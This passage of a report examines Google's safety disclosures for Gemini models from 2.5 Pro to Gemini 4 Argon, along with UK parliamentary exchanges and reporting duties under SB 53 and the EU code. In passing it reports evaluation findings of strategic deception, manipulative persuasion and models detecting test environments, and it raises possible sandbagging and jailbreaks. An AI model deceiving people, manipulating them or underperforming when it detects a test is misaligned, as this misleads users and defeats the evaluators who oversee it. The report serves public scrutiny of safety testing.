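MPs had raised the matter before the letter appeared. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), a page of republished parliamentary records, lists two questions. One, of 24 June, asked whether the technology secretary would discuss the commitments with Google. The other asked for the government's assessment of the company's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, gave the same answer to both, saying that the government expected signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that UK AISI was in discussions with all major developers. She did not say whether Google had complied.

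In the House of Lords on 21 July, Viscount Colville, who later signed the letter, asked whether the missing card strengthened the case for putting safety testing into law. In the exchange, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he described the pledge as a promise made at the 2023 Bletchley summit not to release a frontier model without a safety card. Google had in fact made its pledge in Seoul, and in weaker terms. Lord Vallance, the minister, had just told the House that it would be wrong to rush a general AI bill and that the government would consult first. In reply to Colville, he praised UK AISI's work but did not address Google's conduct.

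In December another signatory, Iqbal Mohamed, opened a Commons debate on AI safety with PauseAI's help. He complained that UK AISI "relies on companies' good will" and called for an AI bill (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, replied that the technology secretary had promised legislation where needed but had not committed to such a bill.

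Google had not changed its account of its record. In January 2026 its head of human rights, Alexandria Walden, appeared before Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members included two signatories, Desmond Swayne and Helena Kennedy. Swayne asked whether people should know when a service uses AI. Walden told him that Google had "traditionally been a leader on transparency" and cited its model cards as one example. The transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), has the wrong year.

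A week earlier, the minister Kanishka Narayan had answered a question about which companies gave UK AISI their latest models before release. The questioner assumed that Google had done so for Gemini 3. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it tests, because of commercial and security sensitivities. UK AISI publishes results where it can. But if a company does not disclose whether the institute tested a model before release, Parliament cannot count on the government to disclose it.

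## Has Google's safety reporting improved since Gemini 2.5 Pro?

Google now publishes safety results faster. The public waited 34 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro's severe-risk test results, but Google published at least a summary of such results alongside each of the next three flagship models below. The level of detail has varied widely, though, and in February 2026 Google released an upgraded reasoning mode with no safety results.

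| Release | Wait for severe-risk results | Form of the results | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 34 days | Pages added to the model card | Testers unnamed, no findings |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | None | Table in the card, plus a 25-page report | Findings given, testers mostly unnamed |
| Deep Think upgrade, February 2026 | Until the Gemini 3.1 Pro card came out | Entries in that card | Not mentioned |
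| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | None | Short table in the card | Not mentioned |
| Gemini 4 Argon, autumn 2026 | None for the public, up to 13 days for the first users | Report of more than 90 pages | Separate sections on independent tests |

### Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) contains a one-page table of verdicts and a link to the separate Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) report. That report covers the other risk domains in much the same depth as cybersecurity. To measure manipulation, for example, researchers recruited 610 people online. Some discussed an issue with Gemini, which had instructions to argue for one side and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers measured how much people's opinions had changed and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

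Gemini 3 Pro swayed people more than flashcards did on most measures, but its results showed no statistically significant difference from Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a separate test with simulated users, it used manipulative techniques more often than 2.5 Pro.

The outside testers' findings are the most valuable addition, because Google had published none for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind disclosed that one evaluation found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". The company's own experts accepted that users might occasionally encounter such behavior but thought severe harm very unlikely, because the model had solved only one of four tests of stealth and three of eleven tests of understanding its own situation. Another evaluation rated the model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second of four levels.

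Google did not say who made any of these findings. The report named only one outside group, Panoplia Laboratories, which had run a laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices with biological work. The Gemini model in that trial was 2.5 Pro. The launch post named several testers, but readers cannot match them to particular results, such as the deception finding. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter suggested that named testers could confirm the basic facts on release day, even if their full reports took longer.

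The FSF report also shows how much a model's safety result depends on where Google sets the threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released in August 2025, had crossed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google at first could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical capability level (CCL), but concluded after later analysis that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on one set of biology benchmarks and about as well on a virology test, but stayed below the alert threshold. Google had revised the framework in September and described the new version as better calibrated to real-world harm, which may be true. A threshold based on likely harm is more useful than one based on test scores alone, but Google did not report how Gemini 3 Pro would have done under the old rules.

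Google disclosed another weakness in its tests. Staff found transcripts in which the model detected that it was in an artificial environment, and in one it wrote, "My trust in reality is fading". A model that detects it is being tested could deliberately underperform, but staff looked for signs of that and found none.

### Deep Think and Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google released the upgraded Deep Think shortly before Gemini 3.1 Pro. It advertised a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, the visual puzzle test, and offered the mode to subscribers on its top plan and selected researchers and companies. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, asked whether he had missed the system card. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, Calvin complained of "really bad incentives" if companies that disclose nothing avoid the scrutiny that others get for disclosing risks.

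After correcting its first statement, Google maintained that the framework did not require new tests. That position is hard to reconcile with the process Google DeepMind had described three months earlier, which requires a further risk assessment for a later version of a model if it has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The upgrade's puzzle score was more than double that of Gemini 3 Pro. An increase that large is a good reason to check for new risks, even though puzzles are a poor measure of danger.

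Gemini 3 Pro had already crossed the alert threshold for the cyber critical capability level, so Google could not assume that the new version would stay below that level, as it had assumed with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Noam Brown, a researcher at rival developer OpenAI, thought the critics were focused on the wrong issue. Models give better answers when they spend more computing power on each one, and anyone can build software that makes an ordinary model do so. On this view, people willing to pay already had access to abilities well beyond Deep Think's. Brown proposed that developers measure what a model can do with a given budget, such as $1,000 of computing and well-designed supporting software. If they did that from the start, releasing a mode like Deep Think would mainly add convenience.

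Mowshowitz replied that if outsiders could build equally good software, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with such software before releasing it, and that if Google's version was better, it needed its own tests. He also argued that convenience matters, since working out how to use $1,000 of computing well is part of the difficulty for a malicious user.

The premise of the exchange was wrong, because the upgrade turned out to run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model that Google had not yet released. Brown's proposal is still a sensible rule for testing, but it does not justify the missing results here.

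Those results appeared in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Most of Google's severe-risk tests focused on Deep Think mode, but it tested cybersecurity both with and without the mode. After accounting for the cost of computing, Google found that Deep Think did considerably worse at cyber tasks than the ordinary model, and even with a lot of computing it did not seem more capable. This is reassuring and roughly the kind of comparison Brown wanted, but Google should have given it to users of the upgrade on the first day.

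Google published the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro promptly. TechInformed's *Google rolls out Gemini 3.1 Pro preview* dates the model's public preview to 19 February, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its cards, gives the same date for the card. In 2025 Google had argued that it could release an "experimental" model before publishing its card, but it did not use the preview label to delay this one.

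The card is thin, however. For the training data, known limitations and risks, Google referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card. It reported the severe-risk tests in a short table, and several entries show a model moving closer to the thresholds:

- **Weapons information.** Google called the model's information "highly accurate and actionable". It had described Gemini 3 Pro's as accurate and only "occasionally actionable".
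- **Cybersecurity.** Google reported an increase in capability but gave no score, although it had published scores for Gemini 3 Pro.
- **Machine learning research.** The average score rose from 1.04 to 1.27, on a scale where 1 matches a human-written reference solution. In one task the model cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution took 94.
- **Misalignment.** The model succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model had solved consistently.

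Google concluded that the model had not reached any CCL. It did not disclose the alert threshold for machine learning research, so a reader cannot tell whether 1.27 is close to it. For more detail on the evaluations, Google referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report, which it had published three months before this model came out.

Mowshowitz found the brief summary "way better than nothing" but "rather unacceptable" for a model that might be among the best in the world. His complaint that it gave no details was slightly unfair, since it included figures for machine learning research. But his main objection is sound, because detail becomes more valuable as a model nears a threshold. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page, where the company promises "full results", still appeared to list only the Gemini 3 Pro report.

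### Gemini 4

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in two stages. On 30 September 2026 Kavukcuoglu announced it as "rolling out soon". *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the first users were vetted cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program, who got the model without its guardrails. Early access lets defenders fix flaws before attackers can use the same model. Google said Argon had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. On 13 October Kavukcuoglu opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, and the model card has the same date.

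The accompanying safety report is by far Google's longest on a single Gemini model. Its conclusion is also more serious than that of any earlier report discussed here, because Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the CCLs for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The verdict includes a safety margin for the limits of Google's tests and of its understanding of how attacks happen. Google could no longer rule out that Argon can give an attacker enough help to cause severe harm, though it did not establish this.

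Argon completed all 12 of Google's simulated cyberattacks, compared with five for the previous generation. Gemini 3 Pro had completed none of 13 in the preliminary tests of 2025. When a model passes every test, the tests can't measure how much more it could do, so Google no longer has the kind of evidence it used to clear Gemini 3 Pro.

The framework allows Google to release such a model if it adds matching safeguards. According to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, an internal governance body must first approve a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable. For Argon, Google described safeguards in training, filters during use, monitoring after launch and action against abusive accounts. It also tested whether the safeguards cover the dangerous requests and how well they withstand jailbreaks, prompts designed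 to get around them.

The case for releasing Argon therefore depends much more on safeguards than the case for Gemini 3 Pro did. This helps outsiders in one respect, because they can try to break the safeguards on a public model but cannot easily measure what the model would do without them. It also makes mistakes more serious. A jailbreak of Gemini 3 Pro would have exposed a model that, according to Google, was not capable enough to reach a CCL, but Google cannot give that assurance about Argon.

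Google included sections on independent testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. Argon also went through a voluntary US government review. But the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia objected in InfoWorld that Google had designed and graded its own tests.

He has a point, since Google wrote the thresholds, chose the tests, and decided through its own governance body that the safeguards were good enough. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 revision, reached a similar conclusion. It welcomed a tougher security standard and the new TCLs, a lower tier of thresholds for significant but less severe harm. But it called the new governance section "thin" and found that the framework still relied on internal judgment "with limited external accountability". Outside tests weaken the objection somewhat, because they can contradict Google's results,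 but the testers do not decide whether Google releases the model.

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October. In late November, Google DeepMind's index of model cards had an entry for Argon but none for Carbon. The index included a card for another model dated 5 November, so Google had updated it since announcing Carbon. Google may have published safety information on Carbon elsewhere, or it may regard the Argon report as covering both models. The second approach would resemble its treatment of Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which it referred readers back to its thorough documentation of the first model in that generation.

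### Transparency scores

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025 gives companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose. Google scored 41, about the average for the 13 companies. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* shows that Google lost points for refusing to name its main sources of new human-written training data, citing safety and security, and for not disclosing what it pays for licensed data.

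The score is a weak guide to safety reporting, because much of the index covers other matters, such as data, computing and how people use the models. A company could publish excellent reports on severe risks and still score badly.

The AI Agent Index, a survey of AI products hosted at MIT, covered the Gemini app in the period of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It records that Google mentioned "external raters" who try to make the app misbehave but did not name them. Google did only partly better with Gemini 3 Pro, when it named some testers but not beside their findings.

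### What the law now requires at release

California law now sets a deadline for safety reporting, which Google's voluntary promises did not. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53 and in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report, which can be a model card, must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

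SB 53 also defines deployment, which none of the voluntary texts did. A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could not avoid this definition just by calling a public model "experimental." If the law had applied in March 2025, Google would probably have had to publish its severe-risk results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the day it released the model.

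Three of Google's 2026 releases raise questions under this wording. Google released the upgraded Deep Think without any results. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card summarizes the tests but does not mention outside evaluators. Argon's first users were defenders looking for flaws in real software, which sounds more like use than evaluation. The public safety report is from October. Google could argue that the February releases were not substantial modifications, or it may have published the required information somewhere other than the model card. In the criticism of Deep Think quoted above, neither Mowshowitz nor Calvin, whose organization co-sponsored SB 53, accused Google of breaking the law.

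The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Google has signed, requires more detail, but most of it goes to the regulator. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's most serious risks and safeguards by the time the model goes on the European market, with a short extension in some cases. They also need independent outside evaluations, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. They have to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. European officials may therefore know who tested a Gemini model and what the testers found, even if Google has not made that information public.
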